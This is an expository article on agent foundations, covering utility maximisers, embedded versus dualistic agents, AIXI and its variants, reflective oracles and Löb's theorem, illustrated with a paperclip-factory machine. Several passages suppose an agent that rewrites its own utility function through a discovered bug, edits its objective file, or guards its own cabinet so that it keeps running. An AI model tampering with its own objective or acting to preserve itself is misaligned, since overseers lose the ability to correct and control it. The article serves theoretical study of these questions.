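# Self-aware utility maximisers and the limits of modelling an agent's own values

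## What a utility maximiser is and what self-awareness could mean for it

A utility maximiser is an agent that gives every possible course of events a number, estimates how likely each course is under each action open to it, and takes the action with the highest expected number. Economists use this idea to model rational choice, and artificial intelligence researchers use it to model a machine with a goal. In the standard version, the agent has a detailed model of the world that does not include itself. Agent foundations, the study of what an agent is and how one could reason well, covers what changes when the agent's model includes the agent.

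### Expected utility and the clip machine

The usual vocabulary, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, set it out, has the agent and its environment taking turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment sends back a percept, which is whatever the agent receives at that step (a camera image, a sensor reading, a message). The record of all actions and percepts so far is the history. The agent's belief gives probabilities for the next percept, given the history and the action just taken. Its policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. Its utility function *u* gives each history a number, higher meaning more preferred. To score a policy π after *t* steps, the agent adds up the utility it expects at each later step, counting each step a little less than the one before:

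$$V^{\pi}(h_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,u(h_{t+1})+\gamma\,u(h_{t+2})+\gamma^{2}u(h_{t+3})+\dots \;\middle|\; h_t,\pi\right]$$

Here $h_t$ is the history after *t* steps, 𝔼 is an average weighted by the agent's beliefs, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the agent prefers earlier utility to later utility. A utility maximiser follows a policy that makes *V*, the value function, as high as possible.

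Suppose a machine runs a factory and values only paperclips. Each day it sends commands to the presses and receives percepts such as camera images and stock levels. It keeps a running count of clips in a register, a slot of memory that goes up by one whenever a clip drops off the line. Its utility function is stored in an ordinary file that the machine can read and write. The function scores each day by the number of clips made that day. It estimates that number from all the machine's percepts instead of just copying the register, so the machine can discover when the register is wrong. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example, in which a chess-playing agent works through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it type in a new utility function for itself.

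Suppose the clip machine has two options this morning. It can keep the old press running, at 100 clips a day for good. Or it can stop for a day to refit the press, making nothing today, with (it believes) an 80% chance of 150 clips a day from tomorrow and a 20% chance of only 50. After a refit the line would make 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 50 = 130 clips a day on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the old press scores 100 + 90 + 81 + …, which comes to 1,000. Refitting scores 0 + 117 + 105.3 + …, which comes to 1,170, so the machine refits. A less patient machine, with a discount factor of 0.7, would get about 333 for the old press and 303 for the refit, and would leave the press alone. (Everitt and colleagues keep the utility of each step between 0 and 1. Dividing every figure here by the factory's maximum output would do that and change neither decision.)

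With only a ranking of outcomes, the machine would know that 150 clips are better than 100 and 100 better than 50, but not whether a good chance of 150 is worth some risk of 50. *Values*, an introductory page on agent foundations, makes the same point with an agent that can go left and change nothing, or go right and get either something good or something bad. It also treats the utility function as an idealisation, since most things we might consider agents represent their values in some other way.

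A fixed objective is a function that stays the same while the agent's beliefs and plans change. Suppose a trial on a spare press lowers the machine's estimate of the chance of a successful refit from 80% to 50%. The expected output after a refit falls to 100 clips a day, so refitting now scores 900 against 1,000 for keeping the old press, and the machine keeps the old press. Its plan has reversed, but the objective in its file is unchanged. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same distinction in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), where he argues that an intelligent agent will routinely want to change its subgoals as it learns, but that this does not apply to its final goals.

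Even the policy can stay the same through all this, because a policy covers every possible history. "Refit, unless a trial goes badly" is a single policy. Everitt and colleagues so do not count ordinary learning as self-modification, a term they reserve for an action that replaces the policy or the utility function the agent will use from the next step on. The clip machine modifies itself when it edits the file, but not when it changes its mind about the press.

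### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

The set-up above separates the agent from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to illustrate what this leaves out. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it. These traits are connected; for example, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts. A world much bigger than she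 is might also contain copies of her, which would make it unclear which events count as her output.

As a dualistic agent, the clip machine would model the presses, the wire and the price of electricity, but its model would include no physical source for its own commands. As an embedded agent, it would also have to model the steel cabinet that issues those commands, which stands next to the third press, shares a power supply with the presses and could be flattened by a forklift.

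The standard dualistic agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. The abstract of the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it as the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour. AIXI begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a program, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simpler environments get more weight. As percepts come in, AIXI discards the programs that would have produced different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* likens it to a scientist who keeps narrowing down which world this is. To choose an action, AIXI considers every way the future could unfold up to some horizon, averages the total reward over the remaining programs by weight, and takes the first action of the best plan. Reward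 is a number included in the percept, so AIXI is a special case of the utility maximiser in which the utility at each step is the last reward received.

Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But no computer could run AIXI, so AIXI cannot form hypotheses about itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that no event in the environment could overwrite its policy, much as a person playing a video game does not suppose that the game is simulating them. The obvious fix is to have AIXI predict its own actions along with its percepts, but Wyeth and Hutter proved that such an agent can fail to learn even a trivially simple environment if an adversary picks the actions.

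*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) formalises the distinction. A model of the environment alone takes the agent's actions as input, while a joint model of agent and environment has no such input because it describes the two as one process that runs by itself. The missing input makes it hard to explain how an agent chooses. Alexei chooses by trying out different button presses in his model and comparing the results. Emmy's action is another fact about her world, and she will only ever take one, so Demski and Garrabrant find it unclear what it would mean for her to "choose" a better action than the others.

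### Four things "self-aware" could mean

Calling the clip machine self-aware could mean any of four things: that it knows it is a physical part of the factory, that it predicts its own actions, that it knows what its utility function is, or that it knows it can alter itself. Any one of these could be true of the machine without the other three.

A clip machine could know that it is the cabinet next to the third press, and keep forklifts away because a flattened cabinet makes no clips. It could do this without forecasting its own next command or ever opening the file, which works in the background. It could also believe, wrongly, that nothing it does could change what is inside the cabinet. Such a machine would still have more than information about a cabinet, because it would know that the cabinet is itself. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) distinguishes knowing facts about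 a thing from knowing that the thing is oneself. It borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry, who noticed a trail of sugar in a shop and only later realised that he was the one making the mess. A clip machine could likewise have a complete wiring diagram of the cabinet and think the cabinet was somebody else's equipment.

The machine can predict its own behaviour without knowing about the file or having a theory of where its commands come from. If it has a log of its last ten thousand commands, it can notice that it usually orders wire on Mondays and put the chance of an order next Monday at 90%. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a worked-out agent of roughly this kind. It assigns probabilities to the different policies it might be running, uses them to predict its own later actions, and takes whichever next action scores best given that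 prediction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

Self-AIXI has a self-model but keeps it separate from its model of the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes it with the dualistic agents, which the paper calls "decoupled". The paper's own embedded agents use a single model for both themselves and the environment. Such an agent assigns probabilities to whole universes that each contain the agent, and its self-model is the part of that belief that predicts its next action from the history so far. The agent can then treat its own actions as evidence about the world and events in the world as evidence about itself.

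Knowing its utility function is a separate kind of self-awareness for a utility maximiser. Every utility maximiser uses its function to evaluate imagined futures, but it knows the function only if it has a true belief about what the function is, so that it could write it down or explain it to another machine. A clip machine that has read the file and can recite it may still think of itself as standing outside the factory, and may assume that the text can never change. It may also have no idea what it will do next week, just as a chess player can know what checkmate is without knowing what her twentieth move will be. Finding the best action can take a great deal of computation even when the formula is short.

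The remaining case is a machine that knows it can alter itself and knows little else. It has noticed that its later choices change after it writes to a certain file. It has never read the file, cannot predict the new choices, and does not know that the file sits on a disk in the factory. Everitt and colleagues use a similar formal model, in which every action has two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other selects the agent's next policy or utility function. The agent's percepts do not depend on the second part, so the agent can rewrite itself completely without being part of its environment.

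An agent can also have the ability to modify itself without knowing about it. Everitt and colleagues distinguish realistic prediction, in which the agent accounts for how a modification will change its later choices, from ignorant prediction, in which it assumes that its current policy will stay in force whatever it does. An ignorant clip machine could have "write to the file" among its commands and plan as though using it would not change its later choices.

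The four are harder to separate in their strongest forms. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a system with "complete directed self-modification" (roughly, the power to work out and make any change to itself, unaided) can also produce its own complete source code. The proof does not cover a system that receives its code from outside, such as from an operator. So a clip machine with full, unaided power over its own program could also produce the text of its utility function, while one that can only overwrite a single file might not be able to.

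An online forum discussion of self-aware maximisers gives a stronger definition, in which a perfectly self-aware agent understands its own implementation well enough to implement itself from scratch. Humans have very little self-awareness by this definition. A clip machine that met it could design a second clip machine, including the hardware and the file, so it would know its utility function and understand its own workings as another part of the factory. It is less clear whether it could predict what it will do tomorrow, because an agent can have a program without knowing what the program will output.

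Ward divides self-awareness a little differently, into knowledge of facts about oneself, knowledge that those facts apply to oneself, introspection, and self-reflection. Self-reflection requires more than anything on the list above, because it includes evaluating oneself and changing oneself as a result. The clip machine can know that its file is writable and still have no standard except clips for judging the file's contents.

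Consciousness is a separate question from self-awareness in the four senses used here, which involve only what the machine can represent, predict and do. Ward also lists the two separately among the properties that people might ascribe to AI systems. Someone who is certain that the clip machine feels nothing can still ask whether it knows where it is, what it will do next, what it values and what it could rewrite.

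### Intelligence and final goals

Nothing so far limits how intelligent the clip machine can be. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The "more or less" allows for exceptions, since a very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible and does not imply that it would be easy to give a very intelligent machine a goal of one's choosing.

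*Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form says that some possible agent estimates how many paperclips each policy would produce and looks for a policy that produces many. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no contorted design or blind spot to keep pursuing paperclips, and that building it involves no difficulty beyond working out how to make them. Both forms allow that some designs cannot have some goals. For example, AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, can only have goals about its own sensory data. Neither form implies that paperclips are worth making. However, the simplest formulas for such agents give them no way to modify themselves, and the entry acknowledges that those formulas alone would not rule out self-reflection undoing the thesis. People disagree on this point, with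 some expecting a self-aware agent to drop an arbitrary goal and others not.

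## How much of itself an agent can model

Suppose the clip machine tries to build a perfect model of the factory. The model is stored in the cabinet, which is inside the factory, so it has to include a model of itself, which has to include another, and so on without end. Demski and Garrabrant count this sort of problem among the main obstacles for embedded agents, whose models have to fit inside the world they describe. How serious the problem is depends on what the machine is trying to know about itself. It can have a complete copy of its own program, but it cannot always work out what that program will do, and in general it cannot prove that its own reasoning is sound.

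### Obtaining its own code

The regress assumes that a model must hold a full-size copy of everything it describes. A text can instead describe itself by giving instructions for its own reconstruction, as in this example:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Following the instruction reproduces the original line. The quoted half copies only the other half, so the line doesn't have to contain a complete copy of itself.

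A program can use the same trick. It has two parts, a procedure and a piece of stored text, and the stored text is a copy of the procedure. When the program runs, the procedure prints an instruction to store the text and then prints the text a second time as ordinary code, and the two together make up the whole program. The recursion theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene makes this general. For any computable procedure *g* that takes the source of a program and an input, there is a program *p* such that

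$$p(x)=g(p,x)\quad\text{for every input }x.$$

A programmer can therefore write a program as though its finished source were already available to it, and the theorem supplies a program for which this is true. The program can start by getting its own source, then count the lines, look for errors in them or run them. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that two programs can have each other's source in the same way.

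With a little extra code, the clip machine could therefore have the complete text of its program, including its utility function. That text doesn't include the contents of the machine's memory, which change as the machine runs. If the memory is full of irregular data, it has no room for a second copy of itself. The rest of the factory is larger still, so the machine's model of its surroundings has to be compressed or approximate.

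### Predicting its own behaviour

A program can't predict its own action by first running a copy of itself, though running a program is the obvious way to find out what it will do. If the clip machine's program begins by running a copy of itself to see whether it will order wire today, that copy begins by running another copy, and so on without end, so none of them reaches the decision about wire.

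A cleverer predictor might analyse the source without running it. Suppose somebody has written such a predictor, *P*, which reads the source of any program and outputs either "order" or "no order". Now consider a program *D* that works as follows:

1. *D* obtains its own source, as the recursion theorem allows.
2. *D* gives that source to *P* and waits for the answer.
3. If the answer is "order", *D* does not order wire. If the answer is "no order", *D* orders it.

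Any answer *P* gives about *D* is wrong. If *P* never answers, *D* waits for ever, and *P* has failed to predict that too. Since *P* could be any predictor, no program correctly predicts every program. Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

A second predictor can still get *D* right whenever *P* answers, by running *P* and reversing its answer, but one could then write another program that consults the second predictor and defeats it. No predictor can stay right about a program that consults it and does the opposite. More computing power does not remove this limit. Fallenstein and colleagues explain that a machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program will ever stop, can predict ordinary programs but cannot in general predict other machines that have the oracle.

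A clip machine on its own has no particular reason to behave like *D*, since defying predictions makes no clips, but competition can supply one. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's source code and can predict each other perfectly. If the first plays heads, the second will foresee this and play tails, but the first will foresee that and play tails too, contradicting the assumption. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore's claim that a perfectly rational machine cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". A lone agent can face a related difficulty, because a forecast of its own choice may change the choice, and people disagree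 about whether an agent can hold probabilities about a choice while making it.

### Proving its own reasoning sound

The machine might give up on forecasting its actions one by one and ask only for an assurance that its reasoning is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. It could then trust its future conclusions without having reached them yet. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, rules this out for a large class of reasoners. Let *T* be a consistent formal system that can do arithmetic and reason about its own proofs, and let □*P* stand for "*T* proves *P*". The theorem is:

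$$\text{If } T \text{ proves } (\Box P\rightarrow P),\ \text{then } T \text{ proves } P.$$

By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" only when *T* can already prove *P*. For example, because *T* is consistent, it cannot prove 0 = 1, so it also cannot prove "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1." Proving that would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

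The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same kind of self-reference as the recursion theorem. One constructs a sentence *L* that is equivalent, in *T*, to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*". Assume that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Then *T* can carry out this argument:

1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. Then *T* also proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*", because *L* is equivalent to that.
2. *T* can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves *L*. Putting the two together, *T* proves *P*.
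3. By the assumption, *P* is then true.
4. So if *T* proves *L*, then *P*. But that is equivalent to *L*, so *L* holds.

This argument is a proof of *L* in *T*. *T* can therefore prove that *L* is provable in *T*, which together with *L* implies *P*.

The theorem matters for an agent that builds successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, model self-modification with "tiling" agents, whose decision systems approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like a tile. Suppose the clip machine acts only when it has proved in *T* that the action is acceptable, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check the successor's future actions individually, because the successor will meet situations and find plans that the machine has not thought of. It needs a general argument.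 The successor will do only what *T* proves acceptable, whatever *T* proves is true, and so whatever the successor does will be acceptable. But a machine that reasons in *T* cannot prove the middle step. It therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even though it has found nothing wrong with the successor, and it has the same trouble with its own later self. (The Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite helps, meets the same obstacle.)

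An agent could vouch for a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own. If the agent reasons in *T* plus an axiom that whatever *T* proves is true, it can vouch for a successor that reasons in *T*. But that successor can vouch only for an agent that reasons in something weaker than *T*, so each generation has to reason in a weaker system than the one before.

All this concerns agents that act on proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though Armstrong did not show that probabilistic agents would approve successors like themselves. Their paper, *Understanding Trust*, sketches such results for expected utility maximisers. In one, an agent chooses its entire policy in a single calculation, in a world where utility depends only on what a policy does and not on how the agent arrived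 at it. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything at once has no later self to trust. Another result covers an agent that chooses one action at a time, but its proof assumes that the agent never gets stuck with a policy that looks best one action at a time but is worse overall. They describe this as a "bold and unjustifiable" belief in the goodness of its own decisions. Löb's theorem therefore does not stop probabilistic agents from trusting themselves, but nobody has yet explained very well where that trust should come from.

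### Knowing the code without knowing the truthfulness

Kleene's theorem shows that the machine can have its own code, and Löb's theorem shows that it cannot prove its own soundness. Knowing its code also conflicts with knowing its soundness, as an informal argument shows. Suppose the clip machine knows that it is program number *n*, meaning that program *n* lists exactly the things the machine knows. Suppose it also knows that everything it knows is true. Let *G* be the sentence "program *n* never lists *G*". The machine can reason that if it knew *G*, then *G* would be true, so program *n* would never list *G*, so the machine would not know *G*. It concludes that it does not know *G*, and therefore that program *n* never lists *G*. But that is what *G* states, so the machine now knows *G*. Program *n* therefore lists *G*, which makes *G* false and contradicts the assumption that everything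 the machine knows is true.

*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) shows that a machine can avoid this problem by giving up one of the two pieces of self-knowledge. Alexander's machine knows which program it is, and everything it knows is true, but it does not know that everything it knows is true. The construction starts with an axiom set for each number *n*, containing arithmetic, the usual laws of knowledge (except the law that whatever one knows is true) and the claim that the machine's knowledge is whatever program *n* lists. For each *n*, some program lists the consequences of set *n*, and by the recursion theorem there is an *n* for which program *n* itself lists the consequences of set *n*. For that *n*, the claim about the machine's code is correct, and so are all the machine's other conclusions.

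The logician T. J. Carlson had earlier proved the complementary result that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some program, as long as it does not know which one. So an ideal reasoner of this sort can know either its exact code or that it is truthful, but not both. The clip machine would be no less accurate if it chose to know its code.

Alexander also reports results for several machines, and they resemble the weakening chain of successors. There can be a series of machines in which each knows the exact code of all the others and also knows that every machine below it in some ordering is truthful, provided the ordering contains no endless descent. If it does contain one, no such machines exist, at least if they must also know some elementary facts about computable ordinals (the numbers logicians use to extend counting past the finite).

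### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

An agent that cannot prove things about itself could still have good probabilistic beliefs about itself. AIXI cannot form such beliefs in its usual way, because it considers only computable hypotheses and is itself uncomputable.

We can describe how far AIXI is from being computable using limit computability, a weaker notion than ordinary computability. A function is limit-computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converges to the right value, even if the program never indicates how close its current guess is. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) compares such a program to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any time to get a preliminary answer. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI is not even limit-computable, although a version that only has to come within a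 small margin ε of the best expected reward is limit-computable.

If two AIXI-style clip machines shared a factory, each would be part of the other's environment, and the hypotheses each used to explain its percepts would not include the correct one. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, call it a pretty fundamental flaw that AIXI's environments cannot contain other systems as powerful as AIXI. Adding more hypotheses does not remove the flaw. If every hypothesis had access to a halting oracle, the best agent for that larger set would need something stronger than a halting oracle, so it would again fall outside the set.

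In game theory, an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability, however small, to the process that generates what the agent sees. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer showed that players with this property can learn to predict one another in a repeated game. Small examples are easy to find. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round *t*, or until somebody defects, and defect from then on". Whatever probabilities a player gives to these, its best reply is another strategy of the same form, so neither player does anything that the other has ruled out. However, this example covers only one known game and a narrow class of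 strategies. The set of all possible strategies is too large for any useful assignment of probabilities. The hard part is to find a set that is rich enough to be interesting and still contains the best replies to a player's beliefs about the strategies in it.

### Joint AIXI

Joint AIXI is Wyeth and Hutter's name for the version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. When the agent acts, the hypotheses that predicted that action gain weight, so acting alone can change the agent's beliefs about its environment.

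Wyeth and Hutter's failure result uses an environment that copies each of the agent's actions, a 0 or a 1, back to it as a reward. Ordinary AIXI gives this environment a fixed positive weight among its hypotheses, so the probability it assigns to a run of correct rewards never falls below that weight, however long the run. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for joint AIXI there is a sequence of actions along which this probability falls to zero. On that sequence, the agent never becomes permanently confident that the next digit will be a copy, although a person would see the pattern almost at once.

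Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence, which no program could generate. Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the actions only because they know of no useful guarantee about the actions the agent would pick. They leave open whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments.

Normalising the probabilities also helps a good deal. Some of the programs behind AIXI's predictions stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. Normalising means dividing them by their total at every step so that they add up to 1. With this correction, the joint model learns to predict any deterministic computable environment that keeps producing percepts, including the copying environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but they have not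 settled the question. The proofs therefore show that one cannot simply add actions to AIXI's data and expect its guarantees to carry over, but they do not show that predicting one's own actions is a mistake.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues removed the contradiction in the diagonal argument in a different way, using a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that program *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where *M* may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

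Suppose a clip machine asks the oracle whether the machine is more than 50% likely to order wire, then does the opposite of the answer. Let *q* be the chance that the oracle answers yes, so the machine orders wire with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* were below ½, the machine would be more than 50% likely to order, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, making *q* equal to 1. If *q* were above ½, the oracle would always have to answer no, making *q* equal to 0. Only *q* = ½ is consistent. The oracle therefore answers by tossing a fair coin, and the machine orders wire half the time. Neither answer is false, because the probability of ordering is exactly 50%. If the machine used a threshold of 30% instead, the oracle would answer yes 70% of the time and the machine would order wire the other 30%.

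Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle meets these conditions for all programs at once. A machine with this oracle can estimate the probability of its own next action to any precision by asking about 50%, then 25% or 75%, and so on. It cannot determine whether the probability exactly equals a given number, which the diagonal argument would require.

The oracle's answer can help determine the behaviour it predicts. Consider a machine that orders wire if the oracle answers that it is likely to, and otherwise does not. An oracle that always answers yes about this machine is right, and so is one that always answers no. Both meet the definition, so whether the machine orders wire depends on which oracle it uses.

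An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two options whose utilities are on a scale from 0 to 1. It defines a coin whose chance of heads is one half plus half the difference between the options' expected utilities, then asks whether heads is more than 50% likely. In the earlier example, refitting the press scored 1,170 and keeping it scored 1,000. If 1,500 is the top of the scale, the coin has a 56% chance of heads, so the oracle answers yes and the machine refits. The machine never has to simulate the factory, so it avoids getting caught in a loop even if the factory contains other machines that are simulating it. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this design play a Nash equilibrium against each other, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the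 oracle.

A reflective oracle provides the rich set of policies that the grain of truth problem asks for. The set consists of the policies that a program can carry out with access to that oracle. It includes all computable policies and best policies for an agent that is uncertain which policies from the set it faces. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gave the first general solution. According to the later *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, which gives a corrected version, the earlier paper did not state or prove the answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem quite correctly.

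No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can make successive guesses that converge on them. By this measure, an agent that includes itself among its hypotheses is easier to approximate than AIXI, which leaves itself out. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as a strong point in favour of the approach, but list its assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious limitation. There is no bound on how long the guesses take to become good. The results for several players also need every player to use the same oracle, an assumption that is hard to justify for strangers but much more natural for one agent predicting itself.

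### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, had a practical reason for building self-prediction into an agent. AIXI has to begin its search through possible futures again after each new percept, and Self-AIXI replaces that search with a forecast of its own behaviour. With ξ for its weighted mixture of environments and ζ for its weighted mixture of policies, it chooses

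$$a_t=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a),$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step *t*, and *Q* is the discounted reward it expects if it takes action *a* now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. Only the present action is optimised. Since the agent picks the best available action, it does at least as well as its self-model expected. The action then goes into the history, the self-model learns from it, and the next forecast assumes slightly better behaviour.

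Catt and colleagues proved that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's performance and AIXI's shrinks to zero over time. They also compared runnable approximations of the two agents in five environments, and the self-predicting version did better in three and equally well in the other two. The proof relies on some assumptions, and a variant of the factory example shows why it needs assumptions like these.

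Suppose that after a refit the clip machine would choose every morning between a slow feed, which makes 150 clips, and a fast feed, which jams and makes 50. AIXI assumes it will choose the better feed, so it scores the refit at 1,350 and keeping the old press at 1,000. Suppose Self-AIXI has never seen itself run a refitted press, and its self-model gives each feed a 50% chance. It expects 100 clips a day after a refit, scores the refit at 900, and keeps the old press. It would have chosen the slow feed every time, but it gets no evidence of this as long as it does not refit, so it makes the same mistake the next morning.

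Catt and colleagues assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that no single action leads, on average, to situations where the agent falls much further short of the best possible result than it usually does. They conjecture that the assumption holds except in exotic cases. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* calls the assumption slightly unnatural and notes that nobody has shown it to hold for any particular combination of policies and environments.

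The 2023 paper also assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, but did not construct a set of policies for which this is true. The later paper constructs such a set using a reflective oracle and proves that it contains the resulting Self-AIXI's policy, which gives the agent a grain of truth about itself. If the oracle is limit-computable, so is the agent. The later paper still relies on the off-policy assumption, so the proof that Self-AIXI ends up performing as well as AIXI still has a gap.

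### Embedded universal predictive intelligence

Meulemans and colleagues give their embedded agents a single model of agent and environment, which sets these agents apart from Self-AIXI. They combine this model with reflective oracles and call the result embedded universal predictive intelligence. It gives some weight to every computable universe, and more to simpler ones. The oracles extend this set to universes that contain agents of the same kind.

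Meulemans and colleagues proved that these agents have the grain of truth property, so two of them can form consistent predictions of each other, even though each must account for the other's predictions about it, and so on to any depth. They also proved that agents with this property converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which each agent comes close to the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others.

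Those beliefs about others follow from the preference for simple universes. A universe in which two clip machines run the same program takes less text to describe than one in which they run unrelated programs, so the agent gives it more weight from the start. Meulemans and colleagues proved that under a prior of this kind, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. If two identical machines play the prisoner's dilemma once, each can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate. An agent that models itself separately from the world would ignore that evidence and defect.

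No ordinary computer could run this agent exactly either, because it weighs every computable universe and needs a reflective oracle to do so. Meulemans and colleagues present it as a possible gold standard for embedded agents, as AIXI is for dualistic ones. Their work shows that complete and consistent self-prediction is possible in principle, but not how an agent with limited memory could approximate it.

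### Agents with limited computing power

Hibbard argues in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* that some of these difficulties come from the infinite sets in the mathematics. According to current physics, the universe can hold at most about 10<sup>120</sup> bits. If the environment's size is limited, there are only finitely many possible programs, histories and policies, and questions about them can in principle be answered by checking every case. An agent could therefore do without the infinite arithmetic that leads to Löb's theorem.

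This does not make self-knowledge easy. Going through all the cases would take far more memory than any agent inside that universe could have. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and limited proof length. The diagonal argument does not depend on infinity, because a finite program can consult a finite predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts. Hibbard suggests that inaccurate models and too little memory and speed are more serious problems for real agents.

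Those limits make it hard for an agent to evaluate improvements to itself. Suppose somebody offers the clip machine a faster processor. To work out what the processor is worth, the machine would have to know what plans it would make with the upgrade, but it cannot compute those plans on its current processor, or at least not before the factory's next command is due. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes that the agent should learn the value of such changes from its own record instead of calculating it.

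The agent looks back at each earlier step and adds up the discounted utility it has received since. It then scales the sum up to estimate what an endless run would have been worth:

$$\text{value of step } i=\frac{u(h_i)+\gamma\,u(h_{i+1})+\dots+\gamma^{\,t-i}u(h_t)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

Three days at 100 clips a day, with a discount factor of 0.9, give 100 + 90 + 81 = 271. Dividing by 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 gives 1,000, which is also the value of running the old press forever. The agent adds these values to its history as if they were observations, then looks for the single program that best explains the whole history, favouring shorter programs. That program models both the environment and the agent's own valuations. The agent uses it to predict the value that would follow each possible next action, and takes the action with the highest predicted value.

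If earlier processor upgrades led to higher values, the model can learn the pattern without simulating the upgraded machine. Hibbard compares this with chess programs, whose playing strength rises with search depth regularly enough to predict how strong an improved program will be before anyone builds it. The agent can also learn from upgrades it sees other machines make. The self-model avoids a regress because it is only an approximation learned from a limited history. The method is computable in finite time, unlike everything from AIXI to embedded universal predictive intelligence, but finding the best program takes so much computation that a real agent would have to approximate that step too.

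The estimates can mislead while the record is short. Suppose the machine refits its press, makes nothing that day and then makes 150 clips a day. The formula gives the refit a value of 0 after the first day, about 711 after the second and about 946 after the third. The figure passes the old press's 1,000 only on the fourth day, and eventually approaches 1,350. A longer record corrects this, but it cannot help with an upgrade unlike any the machine has made or seen, because the self-model has nothing to generalise from.

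## Whether an agent can predict a choice while making it

Suppose the clip machine has read its utility function, knows its own beliefs, and knows that it always takes the action with the highest expected utility. In the earlier example, refitting the press scored 1,170 and keeping the old one scored 1,000, so the machine can deduce that it will refit the press this morning. But if it already knows that it will not keep the old press, it is hard to see what it still has to compare.

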